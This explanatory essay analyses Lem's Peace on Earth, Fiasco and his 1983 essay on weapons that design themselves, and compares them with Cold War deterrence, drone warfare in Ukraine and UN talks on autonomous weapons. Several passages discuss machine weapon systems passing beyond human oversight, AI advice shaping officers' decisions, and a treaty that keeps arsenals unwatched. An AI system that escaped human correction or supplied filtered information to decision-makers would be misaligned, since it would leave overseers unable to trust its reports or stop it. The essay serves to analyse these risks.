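# Stanisław Lem's Fiasco and Peace on Earth: arms races and autonomous weapons

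## The two novels and where they came from

Stanisław Lem (1921–2006) was a Polish writer of science fiction, essays and philosophy, known abroad mainly for the novel *Solaris* (1961). He grew up in a Jewish family in Lwów, now Lviv in Ukraine. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Lem, Stanisław*, he survived the German occupation on false papers, working as a car mechanic and welder, and lost most of his family in the Holocaust. In the mid-1980s he wrote two novels about arms races, *Peace on Earth* and *Fiasco*, the latter his last novel. An arms race is a competition in which each side builds weapons because it fears the other will, leaving neither safer.

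In the satire *Peace on Earth*, the great powers have agreed to disarm the Earth by moving their weapons to the Moon. Each state has a lunar zone in proportion to its territory on Earth, where machines develop and build its weapons and no human may watch. A state could still ship weapons down in a war, so deterrence is supposed to survive the move. Then the governments lose touch with the Moon, and the Lunar Agency sends Ijon Tichy to find out what is happening there. Tichy is a space traveller whose comic adventures Lem had been writing since the 1950s.

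*Fiasco* is a much graver book. A peaceful, united Earth sends a starship towards a distant star where there may be a civilization, and a smaller ship, the *Hermes*, goes on to the planet Quinta to make first contact. Quinta shows signs of intelligent life, but nobody there answers. The crew comes to believe that the planet's powers are stuck in something like Earth's cold war, and has to decide how to respond to their silence.

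Lem told the critic Istvan Csicsery-Ronay, in *Twenty-Two Answers and Two Postscripts* (1986), that he used technical ideas he thought unrealizable only in his satires and kept them out of his "serious" novels, including *Fiasco*. *Peace on Earth* is a comic novel, but its weapons still merit close examination because they come from an earlier essay. In the same interview, Lem called that essay and its companion pieces entirely serious.

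### Berlin, Vienna and the dates

On 13 December 1981 General Wojciech Jaruzelski, then prime minister, imposed martial law in Poland to crush the Solidarity movement. Lem wanted to leave the country. Ebel and Kiefer (2022), in *Vom Kakanischen in Berlin zum ‚Österreichischen Staatspreis‘*, use archives and letters to reconstruct how he did it. His agent for the German-speaking countries persuaded the Polish authorities that he was needed in West Berlin for urgent filming. There, Siegfried Unseld, his publisher at the Frankfurt house Suhrkamp, helped him get a fellowship at the Wissenschaftskolleg, a research institute. In April 1983 Lem wrote to Unseld that he did not want to emigrate, but that he could neither stay neutral nor come to terms with the new rulers. The next month the Austrian Society for Literature invited him to Vienna. He left with his wife and son in July, as soon as they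 had their passports.

He stayed in Vienna for most of the decade. The timeline on Lem.pl, his official website, dates his return to Poland to 1988. Ebel and Kiefer, citing a memoir by Lem's son, date it to 1989, at the time of the first partly free elections.

*Fiasco* began as a commission during this unsettled period. The German publisher S. Fischer offered Lem a very high advance for a novel he had not yet written, and he accepted, for the only time in his career. By his own account on Lem.pl, he knew only that a great cosmic enterprise would end in a spectacular fiasco. He had therefore decided on the failure before he had a planet or a reason for it. If the novel is read as an argument that such an expedition must fail, that argument has to rest entirely on the events leading to the ending.

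Lem's reasons for returning to plotted novels, after years of shorter and odder forms, are less certain. He gave Csicsery-Ronay three: the rising antagonism between East and West, the growing reality of American plans for weapons in space, and his "personal dilemmas as a Pole". He added that this was only his hypothesis. He also wrote that he had not meant *Peace on Earth* as political fiction. In that novel, Tichy comes back from the Moon with the two halves of his brain severed from each other. Lem had wanted to imagine two independent minds developing in one skull, and had read widely in the medical literature to do it. The arms race may thus have been the novel's frame more than its purpose, but Lem named it as the main point of *Fiasco*.

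The books reached readers in a confusing order.

| Work | First publication | In Polish | In English |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Weapon Systems of the Twenty-First Century" (essay) | German, 1983 | 1986 | 1986 |
| *Peace on Earth* | Swedish, 1985; German, 1986 | 1987 | 1994 |
| *Fiasco* | German, 1986 | 1987 | 1987 |

Reference works differ on some of these dates. SF Encyclopedia dates the German edition of *Fiasco* to 1985, but a note that Csicsery-Ronay attached to the interview, in a journal issue of November 1986, still describes the novel as unpublished anywhere. A 1985 edition is hard to reconcile with that note, and Heller (2022), in *Fiasco by Stanisław Lem*, also gives 1986. SF Encyclopedia dates the Polish *Peace on Earth* to 1986 too, probably because of the publisher's notice, which Author Wars' *Pokój na Ziemi* transcribes. The notice carries the year 1987 but states that printing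 ended in June 1986. The text itself is dated May 1984, ten months after Lem moved to Vienna.

The English edition of *Peace on Earth*, a novel about superpower disarmament, did not come out until September 1994, according to its Kirkus review. The Soviet Union had dissolved almost three years earlier. Lem finished *Peace on Earth* before *Fiasco*, but English readers had been able to read *Fiasco* since 1987.

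### The Cold War behind both books

Lem assumed his readers knew about the nuclear stand-off between the United States and the Soviet Union, but readers now need it explained. Its central idea was mutual assured destruction, in which each side is deterred from attacking because the other could destroy it even after being struck first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the enemy's. If the remaining 100 are enough to ruin the attacker's cities, striking first gains nothing, and a government that understands this will not do it.

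The balance depended on those hundred missiles surviving and reaching their targets, so each side had reason to worry about anything that threatened them. Lem described the resulting competition as one of sword and shield. Engineers hardened missile silos, while others made missiles accurate enough to break them. Submarines hid in the ocean, and navies looked for better ways to find them. Satellites watched for launches, and designers planned "killer satellites" to blind them.

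In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a defence against ballistic missiles. The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative, and the press called it Star Wars because much of the planned equipment would sit in orbit. Under mutual assured destruction, a shield is dangerous because it is most useful to the side that strikes first. If one side in the example has a shield that stops 95 of every 100 missiles, a full attack of 1,000 missiles still gets 50 through, still a catastrophe. But if that side strikes first and leaves its rival with only a hundred missiles, just five get through. The rival cannot be sure of the shield owner's intentions, so it has good reason to build more missiles or prepare an attack on the shield. The real programme never produced a defence nearly that good, but the fear of one was enough to keep both sides building.

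Lem complained to Csicsery-Ronay that politicians and columnists in the Star Wars debate wrote as if some stage of technology could be made permanent, when every stage gives way to the next. On this view, a missile shield would give temporary protection at best. He did not think science itself caused the arms race. In a world without antagonism, he said, people could in theory control technological development. He offered no solution for a world where neither side trusts the other to keep its agreements. There, he said, "each side maximizes its efforts to prevent being overtaken by the other", and both may end up in what he called a technological foxhole.

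The governments in *Peace on Earth* try to escape this situation by treaty. In *Fiasco*, the crew of the *Hermes* brings a theory of it and uses that theory to interpret a planet about which they know almost nothing else.

### A review of a book from the year 2105

The weapons of *Peace on Earth* first appeared in Lem's review of an imaginary book. He had been writing such pieces since *A Perfect Vacuum* (1971), a collection of these reviews, and in 1973 he published a volume of introductions to imaginary books. He said he wrote this way out of impatience, because a novel took a great deal of routine labour and a review let him set out the idea without it. Some of the pieces are parodies, but others are serious enough to mislead readers. Lem reported that historians had tried to order the imaginary two-volume German study of genocide that he reviewed in "Provocation" (1980).

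Lem's *Weapon Systems of The Twenty First Century* (1983) opens with a joke about secrecy. The narrator has borrowed some volumes of twenty-first-century military history from a Dr. R.G., who has since died. Afraid of what he knows, he decides that science fiction is the safest place to hide the truth, because nobody will take it seriously there. As evidence that this works, he cites the page and line of an earlier Lem novel, *His Master's Voice*, where a doctrine of economic attrition matches the later American idea of arming the enemy to death. The book itself, *Weapons Systems of the Twenty-first Century: The Upside-down Evolution*, is "published in 2105" by authors not yet born. Its first volume covers weapons from 1944 onwards, and its second tells how the nuclear arms race led to the "unhumanizing" of warfare, Lem's word for replacing people with machines. The third deals with the consequences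 for world history, but the narrator reports only on the first two.

A historian writing in 2105 already knows how things turned out, so Lem can present a forecast as settled fact, in the same confident past tense as Hiroshima. The essay mixes real history, extrapolation from the weapons of 1983, and pure invention without changing its voice, which makes its argument harder to judge. A reader has to separate the premises from the story and assess each one individually.

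The review was published before the novel. Lemopedia's *The Upside-down Evolution German Suhrkamp 1983* lists the first edition, an 84-page Suhrkamp paperback in Edda Werfel's German translation. The Polish text first appeared in the collection *Biblioteka XXI wieku* ("Library of the 21st Century"). Author Wars' *Biblioteka XXI wieku* records that printing finished in March 1986 and that the three pieces are dated 1982 and 1983, with Berlin given as the place for two of them. By then an English translation was already on sale in *One Human Minute*, which Kirkus Reviews' *One Human Minute* dates to 17 February 1986.

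Lem then had his character Ijon Tichy read the imaginary book in chapter 2 of *Peace on Earth*. The passages Tichy reads repeat part of the 1983 review almost word for word. He learns the theory of the new weapons from the book before he goes to the Moon.

### Two forerunners

Philip K. Dick's story "Second Variety", published in an American magazine in 1953, already had weapons that build themselves. A nuclear war between the Soviet Union and the West has ruined most of the Earth. The losing Western side turns the war around with "claws", small bladed robots that hunt down anything alive. Claws are autonomous weapons, meaning that once activated, they select and attack targets without further human decision. Automatic underground factories make the claws, and the West lets the factories improve the designs without supervision. Western soldiers wear a radiation tab that keeps the claws away.

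The factories then produce models that nobody ordered. These look like a wounded soldier or a small boy with a teddy bear, so that soldiers will let them into their bunkers. The tab gives no protection against them, and they kill people on both sides. At the end, the last human character notices that the models have begun to make weapons for use against one another. Dick had already seen that when machines design weapons as well as build them, a safeguard that works against the old model fails against the new one, and the people relying on it find out too late. His machines grow more elaborate and more human with each generation, while Lem's grow smaller and simpler. Lem admired Dick and wrote about him in the 1970s, but the similar plots do not prove that he borrowed from this story.

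The small machines come from Lem's novel *The Invincible* (1964). The crew of a heavily armed spaceship lands on the desert planet Regis III to look for a sister ship. They find its crew dead and the planet occupied by tiny metal "flies". A single fly is harmless, but under threat the flies gather into huge clouds and generate electromagnetic fields strong enough to wipe human memories. They have almost no intelligence and make no plans. The searchers attack them with heavier and heavier weapons and eventually give up.

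Lauda, a scientist on board, explains that an alien ship landed on Regis III millions of years ago and that its automatic machines outlived its living passengers. The machines fought the planet's native life and each other, and the kinds that exist now are the ones that survived. Lem called this process necroevolution, the evolution of non-living machines by competition and selection.

The literary critic N. Katherine Hayles, in *Stanisław Lem's Prescient Vision of Artificial Life* (2020), explains why selection on Regis III favoured small machines. The machines live on sunlight, and a smaller machine needs less of it. The members of a swarm also don't need to be clever. In computer simulations of fish and birds, each animal reacts only to the four or five nearest to it, by rules that take a few lines of code, and the group as a whole moves in complicated ways. Hayles takes this as confirmation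 of Lem's insight, and it does support his account of how swarms behave, but it doesn't explain the harder step of how machines would come to reproduce with variations. Hayles grants that Lem hardly tried to explain this. He simply supposed that the machines could manufacture themselves and change as they did so.

Culture.pl connects the clouds of micro-machines in *Peace on Earth* with the cloud on Regis III in *The Invincible*. Nobody designed the swarm in *The Invincible*, which formed over millions of years on a planet without people. In the 1983 review, Lem has military engineers develop the same kind of weapon deliberately, within about a century, to try to win an arms race.

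## Why weapons pass out of human hands

Catherine S. Leach translated the 1983 review as "The Upside-Down Evolution" in *One Human Minute*. Life on Earth began with microscopic organisms and only later produced large ones, while Lem's weapons shrink from bombers and aircraft carriers to machines the size of insects. As the weapons shrink, people drop out of war, first as soldiers and later as weapon designers. Lem gives six reasons for this, scattered through a good deal of satire. They don't all depend on each other, so some can be wrong without invalidating the rest.

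### A million parts

Lem starts with nuclear arsenals that have become too complicated to trust. Satellites, submarines, missiles and command posts have to work together within minutes, and each added part creates another way to fail. If a system has a million elements and each fails one time in a million, Lem writes, "a breakdown is certain". In a *New York Times* review reproduced in Lem.pl's *Lem at Amazon*, Gerald Jonas credited him with explaining the point "in mathematical terms".

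The mathematics needs a correction. If the parts fail independently, the chance that at least one of them fails in a given run is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

Lem seems to have mistaken an average of one failure per run for a guarantee of one in every run. Over ten runs a breakdown is nearly certain, with a probability above 99.99%, but a system for fighting a nuclear war would run only once.

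Engineers guard against such failures with backups, as Lem knew. If every part in the example has an independent backup, both fail together one time in a trillion, and the chance that any of the million pairs fails drops to about one in a million. Lem replied that duplication would require too many copies. The American space shuttle carried several computers in parallel. By his reckoning, an automatic ship on a long voyage might need fifty, which would vote on every decision and suffer "the woes typical of democracies". This argument is weak, since computers that run the same calculation have no opinions to reconcile. A more serious problem is that backups often fail together. Copies of one program contain the same mistakes, and an enemy who can blind one satellite can probably blind the next. Engineers find such faults by testing, and Lem's argument is stronger here because nobody can hold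 a trial run of a nuclear war.

The same sum applies to a swarm of a million synsects, Lem's synthetic insects. The chance that at least one fails is still 63%, but the swarm then loses only a millionth of its strength and carries on. The calculation therefore favours weapons whose parts can work without each other, whether or not the parts are simple. Russia's drone raids on Ukraine already work this way, with aircraft far larger than insects. In *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army that draws on 38 interviews, Molloy counts 999 drones in the largest raid, in March 2026. Ukraine's defences stopped more than 90% of drones that month. Even at that rate, up to a hundred of the 999 would get through.

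### The price of an aeroplane

Weapons were also becoming too expensive to buy. In Lem's account a First World War aeroplane cost about as much as a good car, and a comparable one in the Second World War cost as much as thirty. By the end of the century the price of a jet interceptor or a stealth bomber was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and planners expected to pay a billion for an aircraft in the year 2000. At this rate each superpower could afford only 20 to 25 new planes over the next eighty years. (*Peace on Earth* has slightly different numbers: twenty cars, and 18 to 22 planes over seventy years.)

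Meanwhile, the price of machine control fell sharply. Genetically engineered bacteria grew circuits smaller than a fly's egg, and a handful of them cost no more than a handful of corn. Armies began to replace their people with machines when the falling curve met the rising one, partly because young men in rich countries were no longer willing to die for their country.

The forecast of 25 planes holds only if the price keeps rising for all eighty years. At a steady billion dollars each, 25 planes would cost about $310 million a year over that period, which a superpower could easily afford. Governments can also change what they buy. The United States stopped building the B-2 stealth bomber after 21 aircraft, at about two billion dollars each including development. It later bought hundreds of F-35 fighters, each for a small fraction of that price.

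A further problem with the crossing of the curves is that one shows the price of a whole aeroplane and the other shows only the price of something to steer it. Making the pilot cheaper leaves most of the cost of an expensive plane in place. An army cares more about how a weapon's price compares with the price of whatever it destroys. Lem also makes this comparison in *Peace on Earth*, where he remarks that a warhead cannot cost much more than its target is worth.

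The war in Ukraine has borne out that version of his claim. Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with a long-range drone, the Geran, which costs $35,000 to $45,000 by Molloy's figures. A missile to stop it can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions. Ukraine has therefore turned to interceptor drones that cost $1,000 to $5,000 each and now account for a third of the Russian aerial targets it destroys. In June 2025, Ukrainian agents smuggled small drones close to Russian airbases and destroyed or damaged 41 military aircraft. Molloy puts the damage at about $7 billion.

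Output has grown to match. Seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, according to Molloy, and in 2025 more than 500 companies made 4.5 million of the small piloted kind alone. In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky put total production at 10 million a year, with a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). By October, according to the defence ministry, the army had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*). Consumer electronics made the drones cheap, a role Lem had imagined for bacteria, and Ukrainian makers still depend on China for most of their motors, magnets and processors.

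People are still on the battlefield in Ukraine, even though Molloy and The Kyiv Independent both estimate that small drones now cause around 80% of casualties there. Ukraine wants its soldiers out of danger, and its ground robots carried out more than 7,000 missions in January 2026, many of them to carry supplies or fetch the wounded, according to The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026). But people still have to occupy the ground and operate the drones. Molloy estimates that one battalion's drone platoon needs about 30 people, and reports that both armies hunt drone operators as their most valuable targets. Some interceptor pilots have moved much further back and can now work from Kyiv, Lviv or abroad.

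Lem's curves thus explain why soldiers move away from the front, but not why they would stop controlling the weapons. He also misjudged who would automate first. In *Peace on Earth*, poor countries cannot afford to automate and must keep fighting with human soldiers, whereas in Ukraine the poorer and smaller side took the lead because it was short of soldiers.

### What a wasp can do

Cheap circuits can replace soldiers only if soldiering doesn't require intelligence. Lem's experts of 2040 are amazed that their predecessors struggled so long to build artificial intelligence, when 97.8 percent of jobs don't require any intelligence. These jobs require a command of the situation, skill, care and enterprise, all of which insects have.

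His example is a digger wasp. She paralyses a cricket with a sting that keeps it alive for her larva to eat. She then digs a burrow, leaves the cricket beside it while she checks inside for damp and ants, drags the cricket in and lays an egg on it. Lem suggests that a wasp may have enough nerve tissue to drive a truck to a distant city, if evolution had programmed her to do so. Intelligence can even be a handicap in a soldier, because a thinking soldier is less willing to die than a bee defending its hive.

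The standard reply to this example comes from an experiment on the same kind of wasp. In the nineteenth century the French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved a wasp's cricket a short way off while she was inspecting her burrow. She came out, dragged it back to the entrance and went in to inspect again. Fabre moved it about forty times, and each time she repeated the inspection. Philosophers have since used the story to show that behaviour that looks careful can be a fixed routine, which one small change can trap in a loop. They tend to leave out that Fabre found other wasps of the same species caught on after two or three attempts. Even so, an enemy would look for this kind of loop in a weapon, and would do so more skilfully than Fabre did.

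Lem also argued more generally that instinct must be easier to make than intelligence, because it appeared almost a billion years earlier. That order holds for natural selection, but engineers had machines that could beat most people at chess long before they had one that could fly through a wood like a wasp. Lem had reasoned from evolution in the same way twenty years earlier, in his philosophical book *Summa Technologiae*, with a better result. According to the blog post *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, he expected useful machines to work "more or less" well, by approximation, instead of deducing everything from logical premises. That describes today's neural networks fairly well.

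His forecast of "artificial nonintelligence" has proved much less accurate. AI has advanced mainly through large general models, which are trained on enormous amounts of human writing and can take on tasks that nobody programmed in advance. In his essay, Lem mocks the researchers who taught computers to "carry on stupid conversations", but their approach turned out to be the productive one.

Lem was closer to the truth about what goes inside the weapons. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar for the American think tank CSIS, describes Ukrainian firms training small models on small datasets so that they run on cheap chips. These models have something of the wasp's weakness. Each side keeps changing its camouflage and decoys, so engineers have to keep retraining the models on fresh images from the front.

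Soldiering also involves more than finding and hitting a target. One person Molloy interviewed pointed out that a drone operator who sees a group of infantry has to judge whether they are about to attack, bringing reinforcements or carrying out wounded, and said that this takes battlefield experience. Such judgement doesn't seem to fit anywhere in Lem's list of insect virtues.

### Smaller than the blast

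Lem argues from the extinction of the dinosaurs that the machines must be tiny. About 65 million years ago, a meteorite some ten kilometres across struck the Earth, and its dust shut out the sun for months. The giant reptiles died out. Insects, by his figures, lost perhaps 50,000 of their 750,000 species, and bacteria were unharmed. He concludes that the greater the destructive force, the smaller a system must be to survive it. An army under atomic attack would therefore have to scatter and shrink. Human soldiers cannot be made smaller, so the engineers build synsects, which dig in at the first warning and crawl out after the explosion to go on fighting.

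Lem's own account of the extinction undermines the rule. In it, the catastrophe killed the large animals indirectly, by hunger, once the plants had withered. They died because they needed so much food, which has little to do with surviving an explosion. A species can also recover from a few survivors, but an army can do so only if it breeds. Smallness is a disadvantage in the heat of a blast, because a small body has more surface for its mass and warms up faster. A swarm would survive by being spread out and very numerous. Lem makes this point when he compares bombing synsects to firing nuclear weapons at clouds, where the holes soon fill with more cloud.

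Small machines like Lem's microarmies have other problems. The roboticist Robin Murphy wrote in a Robohub review of the novel, *Peace on Earth (1987)* (2022), that Lem "hand waves over limiting factors such as power and communication". A smaller flying machine can carry less energy and is pushed about more by the weather. Rain keeps most small drones on the ground. Molloy describes how several days of dense fog in November 2025 allowed a Russian column to advance on the city of Pokrovsk, although Ukrainian drones would have destroyed it in normal conditions.

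This part of the argument looks the weakest as evidence from Ukraine accumulates. Cheap drones have taken over work from tanks and artillery, so the weapons doing the killing have become smaller on the whole. But the drones themselves have grown. CSIS found that Ukrainian units moved from models with seven-inch propellers to ones with nine- or ten-inch propellers for more range and heavier loads. Nuclear weapons were supposed to make Lem's soldiers shrink, but nobody has used one in war since 1945, so that pressure has never taken effect. Armies have scattered anyway, because drones watch them constantly and strike whatever gathers in one place.

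### When orders cannot get through

Nuclear explosions would also cut the links between weapons and their commanders, so Lem's machines have to carry their instructions with them. He describes two ways of organising them. Under the principle of autonomy, an army moves like a column of ants or a cloud of locusts, and each machine follows its built-in programme without needing orders from headquarters. Under the principle of telotropism, the parts of a weapon approach separately from many directions and assemble only at the target. Lem imagines a nuclear charge that travels as dust, too thin for any defence to tell from fog.

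Telotropism requires parts to meet at the right place and moment, so they need some way of finding each other even when all other communication has been cut off. In *Peace on Earth* Lem also noticed that an enemy might trick the cloud into coming together too early.

Radio jamming in Ukraine has had the effect that Lem expected from nuclear explosions. Both armies jam the signals between drones and their pilots, which gives them a strong reason to put more of the guidance on board. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) lists escape from jamming among the main attractions of AI for both sides. CSIS reports that self-navigating drones reach their targets about 70 to 80 percent of the time, against 10 to 20 percent for drones under constant manual control. An attack that once took eight or nine drones may take one or two. These figures rest on interviews with Ukrainian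 officers and manufacturers, who have an interest in the technology, and a "hit" can mean landing within a reasonable distance of the target. Even half that improvement, though, would be very valuable to an army.

Few of the drones had this ability when CSIS counted. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the nearly two million built that year. In mid-2026 Molloy still called AI guidance in the last stage of an attack "immature and unreliable at scale".

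Lem overlooked that people can also repair the link. Drone crews changed frequencies and used other drones to relay their signals. In March 2024, observers first recorded Russian drones trailing a hair-thin optical cable, which jammers cannot affect, and Ukrainian forces copied the method within about a week. The cable keeps a human pilot in control all the way to the target. *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*, from the Institute for the Study of War, reports that Russian forces in Ukraine looked for other means of communication when SpaceX blocked them from its Starlink satellite service in February 2026. They had already begun using mesh networks, in which drones relay signals to one another. Broken communications do push armies towards autonomy, as Lem predicted, but so far armies have mostly found it easier to restore communications.

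How far autonomy has already gone depends partly on what counts as an autonomous weapon. If a person picks out a vehicle and the drone only follows it for the last few seconds, the person has chosen the target. CSIS found that drones usually worked this way in early 2025, and that people still made the decision to attack. Molloy, writing a year later, describes a small number of drones on both sides that can identify a target and home in on it "without further operator input". Such a drone is an autonomous weapon if no one has approved the target beforehand. The need for speed may make more weapons autonomous than jamming does. Molloy warns that a mass drone attack could unfold faster than people can approve each shot, and recommends that they set the rules of engagement in advance. Lem feared this kind of system because "lightning-fast systems made lightning-fast mistakes."

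Real swarms, in which drones communicate and decide together, are further off. CSIS found only small experiments, and none with those abilities. Britain has since signed an agreement with Ukraine for battlefield data to help develop AI swarms, according to Powers, so governments evidently expect them to work.

A swarm would also have to tell friend from foe, which Lem considered the greatest problem of unhuman warfare. His synsects can't exchange radio passwords, so they recognise friends as an immune system does, by something like antigens and antibodies. Ukrainian drone crews already have this problem, even with people in charge. They have to warn neighbouring units before flying over them, and one told Molloy of a joke that friendly jamming is worse than enemy jamming.

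### Weapons that design weapons

In Lem's second stage, people stop designing the machines. "Construction battalions" of tiny machines design new microsoldiers, test them in combat and send the successful ones into mass production. The resulting army resembles an ecosystem, full of rivalries and dependencies, and a whole university senate would not have the wisdom even to inspect it. Generals keep their posts for a while, then lose them to computers that plan better. Some of the generals join a terrorist underground, which is suppressed by miniature police modelled on a cockroach.

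None of the earlier premises implies that machines will take over weapon design, since people could still design weapons that are cheap, small and out of contact. Lem gives his best reason elsewhere in the essay, where he remarks that inventions were arriving faster than industry could build them. Weapons became obsolete before they reached the troops, and planners would have needed to see 25 years ahead. If machines could design weapons faster than people, a government afraid of falling behind would have to let them. Lem also thought that arms talks failed because of this pace.

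The rapid pace of change, at least, is real. Drone crews told Molloy that conditions change weekly and that equipment from a few months ago no longer works. But hundreds of competing companies, talking directly to soldiers, have so far kept up by building equipment cheap enough to throw away, so nobody had to plan a generation ahead. Software is a little closer to what Lem described. People choose the images used to train a target-recognition model and decide when to install it, but nobody writes the rules it uses to distinguish a tank from a lorry.

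Human oversight requires people to know what a system is doing and to be able to correct or stop it. They can often do that without knowing how every part works, and no general has ever understood every part of an army. Lem's claim that no commander could grasp the whole therefore does not by itself show that oversight would fail. But people do need trustworthy reports and a working means of stopping the system, and machines that design their own successors could deprive them of both.

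People can also keep the final decision but lose much of their control over it. In Lem's essay, politicians come to rely on computers for advice. They believe they are reasoning for themselves, but the computers have already selected and processed all the information they use. Ukrainian commanders are not in that position, though some of the conditions for it exist. Drones supply 86% of their targeting data, according to Molloy's figures. CSIS estimates that AI has replaced 99% of the human labour in some kinds of intelligence analysis, such as sifting intercepted messages. An officer who approves a strike on this basis may have no other way to check what the target is.

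## The Moon treaty and weapons that no one may watch

Lem ends the 1983 essay by arguing that if governments hand war over to machines because they fear one another, any agreement to stop will come too late. Diplomats take years to settle a text while engineers keep inventing, so the ban is out of date by the time anyone signs it. He compares this to debating a ban on Greek fire, the burning liquid that Byzantine ships sprayed at their enemies, until somebody invents gunpowder.

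### Talks slower than inventions

Suppose talks take nine years and a new generation of weapons appears every three. If diplomats start negotiating a ban on generation 1 when it appears, generation 4 will be out by the time they sign. If they then start on generation 4, they will finish just as generation 7 comes out. To ban a weapon while it is still the newest, they would have to finish in less than three years.

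The essay's narrator goes further and claims to have seen a mathematical proof that disarmament is impossible. He doesn't give the proof, and the arithmetic above is far from being one. Weapons that are no longer the newest can still kill a great many people, so getting rid of them is worthwhile. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated for six years over medium-range nuclear missiles, and both still had them in service when they signed the INF Treaty in 1987. They destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty.

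A treaty can also ban a purpose or an effect instead of a particular device. Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, states promise not to make or keep germs or toxins, whatever their origin, in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. Genetic engineering took off the following year, and the ban covered its products without amendment. Even Greek fire is a poor example for Lem's case, because a 1980 protocol restricts the use of weapons designed mainly to start fires or burn people, a definition that covers both Greek fire and napalm.

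Such wording keeps a treaty up to date but doesn't make anyone obey it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ weapons programme after signing. Ken Alibek, who helped run the programme, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had never believed President Nixon's announcement that America was giving up such weapons. They assumed the Americans were just hiding the work better.

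In a separate argument that applies here, Lem thought negotiators could not offer to give up a weapon, because the other side would conclude that they had a newer one. That inference is reasonable. Suppose a government puts the chance that its rival has a secret successor at 25%. A rival with a successor can easily spare the old weapon and would offer to scrap it 80% of the time, while a rival without one would do so only 20% of the time. Once the offer arrives, the chance of a successor rises to 57%. Inspections can weaken this inference, since a government with something to hide is much less likely to invite inspectors in. The INF Treaty allowed each side to visit the other's missile bases. Lem's essay does not consider such inspections.

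### Twelve years in Geneva

Since 2014, diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols covering mines, incendiaries, blinding lasers and other weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on an agreement, and the member states held a Review Conference in Geneva that November.

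Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reports that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the most detailed account of the drafting, though he writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, every operative part of it was in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the the protocol became a "framework protocol" in the draft, and nobody seemed sure what that was. By about two on Saturday morning it had become an "instrument", still with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three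 they were gone, and the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years, without settling whether it would be binding.

*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes an explanation from Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, that Lem would have recognised: "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." It also quotes campaigners who blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

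The campaigners' explanation fits the events better. The subject of the talks is still current after twelve years because diplomats define autonomous weapons by what they do, not how they work. That definition covers drones that nobody had built in 2014. The talks stalled because the states best able to make such weapons did not want to give them up, and the consensus rule let them block a ban for everyone. Delay probably made this worse, because in 2014 armies had few such weapons to give up. The same convention banned blinding lasers in 1995, before they came into general use.

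Some difficult definitions are still unsettled. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told AFP (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026) that the next stage should work out which weapons states can forbid and which they can only regulate. A drone that follows a target picked by a person will be one of the hard cases to classify.

Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to seek a treaty outside the convention. Campaigners have done this before with anti-personnel landmines. Canada called for a treaty banning them in October 1996, and governments signed one fourteen months later, though the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving because they feared a Russian attack. Governments had agreed the landmine treaty quickly enough and its wording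 had lasted, but it lost those members to the fear of a rival, which Lem saw as the force driving the arms race.

### A treaty that bans nothing

The governments in *Peace on Earth* avoid the problem of outdated bans by no longer trying to ban weapons. In the book that Tichy reads in chapter 2, summit meetings fail, which forces the powers to accept a "Geneva Agreement" that sends all weapons to the Moon.

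Each state has its own zone on the Moon and keeps no weapons on Earth. Automatic factories in the zone take over weapons development and production. Their programs design new weapons, test them in simulated battles and build on the winners, so the arms race continues without people. No government may look at the weapons, even those from its own factories. If war threatens, a state can still call its weapons to Earth.

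In some respects the treaty is cleverer than a ban. New inventions can't make it obsolete, because it doesn't depend on what anyone invents. States also don't have to worry that they will fall behind by disarming, since their machines are still competing on the Moon.

The rule against looking, though, is the opposite of what real negotiators wanted. Lem's governments expect to be safer if nobody counts the weapons. In their 1972 arms control treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's spy satellites. Each wanted to count the other's missiles and accepted that its own would be counted.

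Keeping governments ignorant of both arsenals could deter them from attacking. Suppose a government would gain 1 from winning a war and lose 10 from losing it. It should attack only if its chance of winning is above 10/11, or about 91%. A government that has studied both arsenals might sometimes be that confident, but one that knows nothing about either has no reason to put its chances much above half. Ignorance also keeps a government from discovering that it is falling behind and attacking while it still can.

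But this works only if everyone stays ignorant. A state that secretly looked at the Moon and found itself far ahead would be tempted to attack, so every state has a reason to look and to suspect the others of looking. The treaty would therefore need inspectors to check that no state is secretly observing the Moon.

It is harder to say whether deterrence survives. Deterrence depends on what an attacker expects to suffer, so a defender doesn't strictly need to know what is in its own arsenal, and fear of something unknown on the Moon might be enough. The defender does need to be able to summon its weapons, and both sides have to believe that the weapons will come and attack the right country. A general who has never seen the weapons can't promise that. The Moon's distance would make a surprise attack difficult, since Apollo crews took about three days to travel between the Earth and the Moon,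 while a missile takes half an hour to travel between continents. But in a crisis, the state that called its weapons first would have them first, so every government would be under pressure to call early. European armies had a similar problem with their railway timetables in 1914.

### How the Moon fell silent

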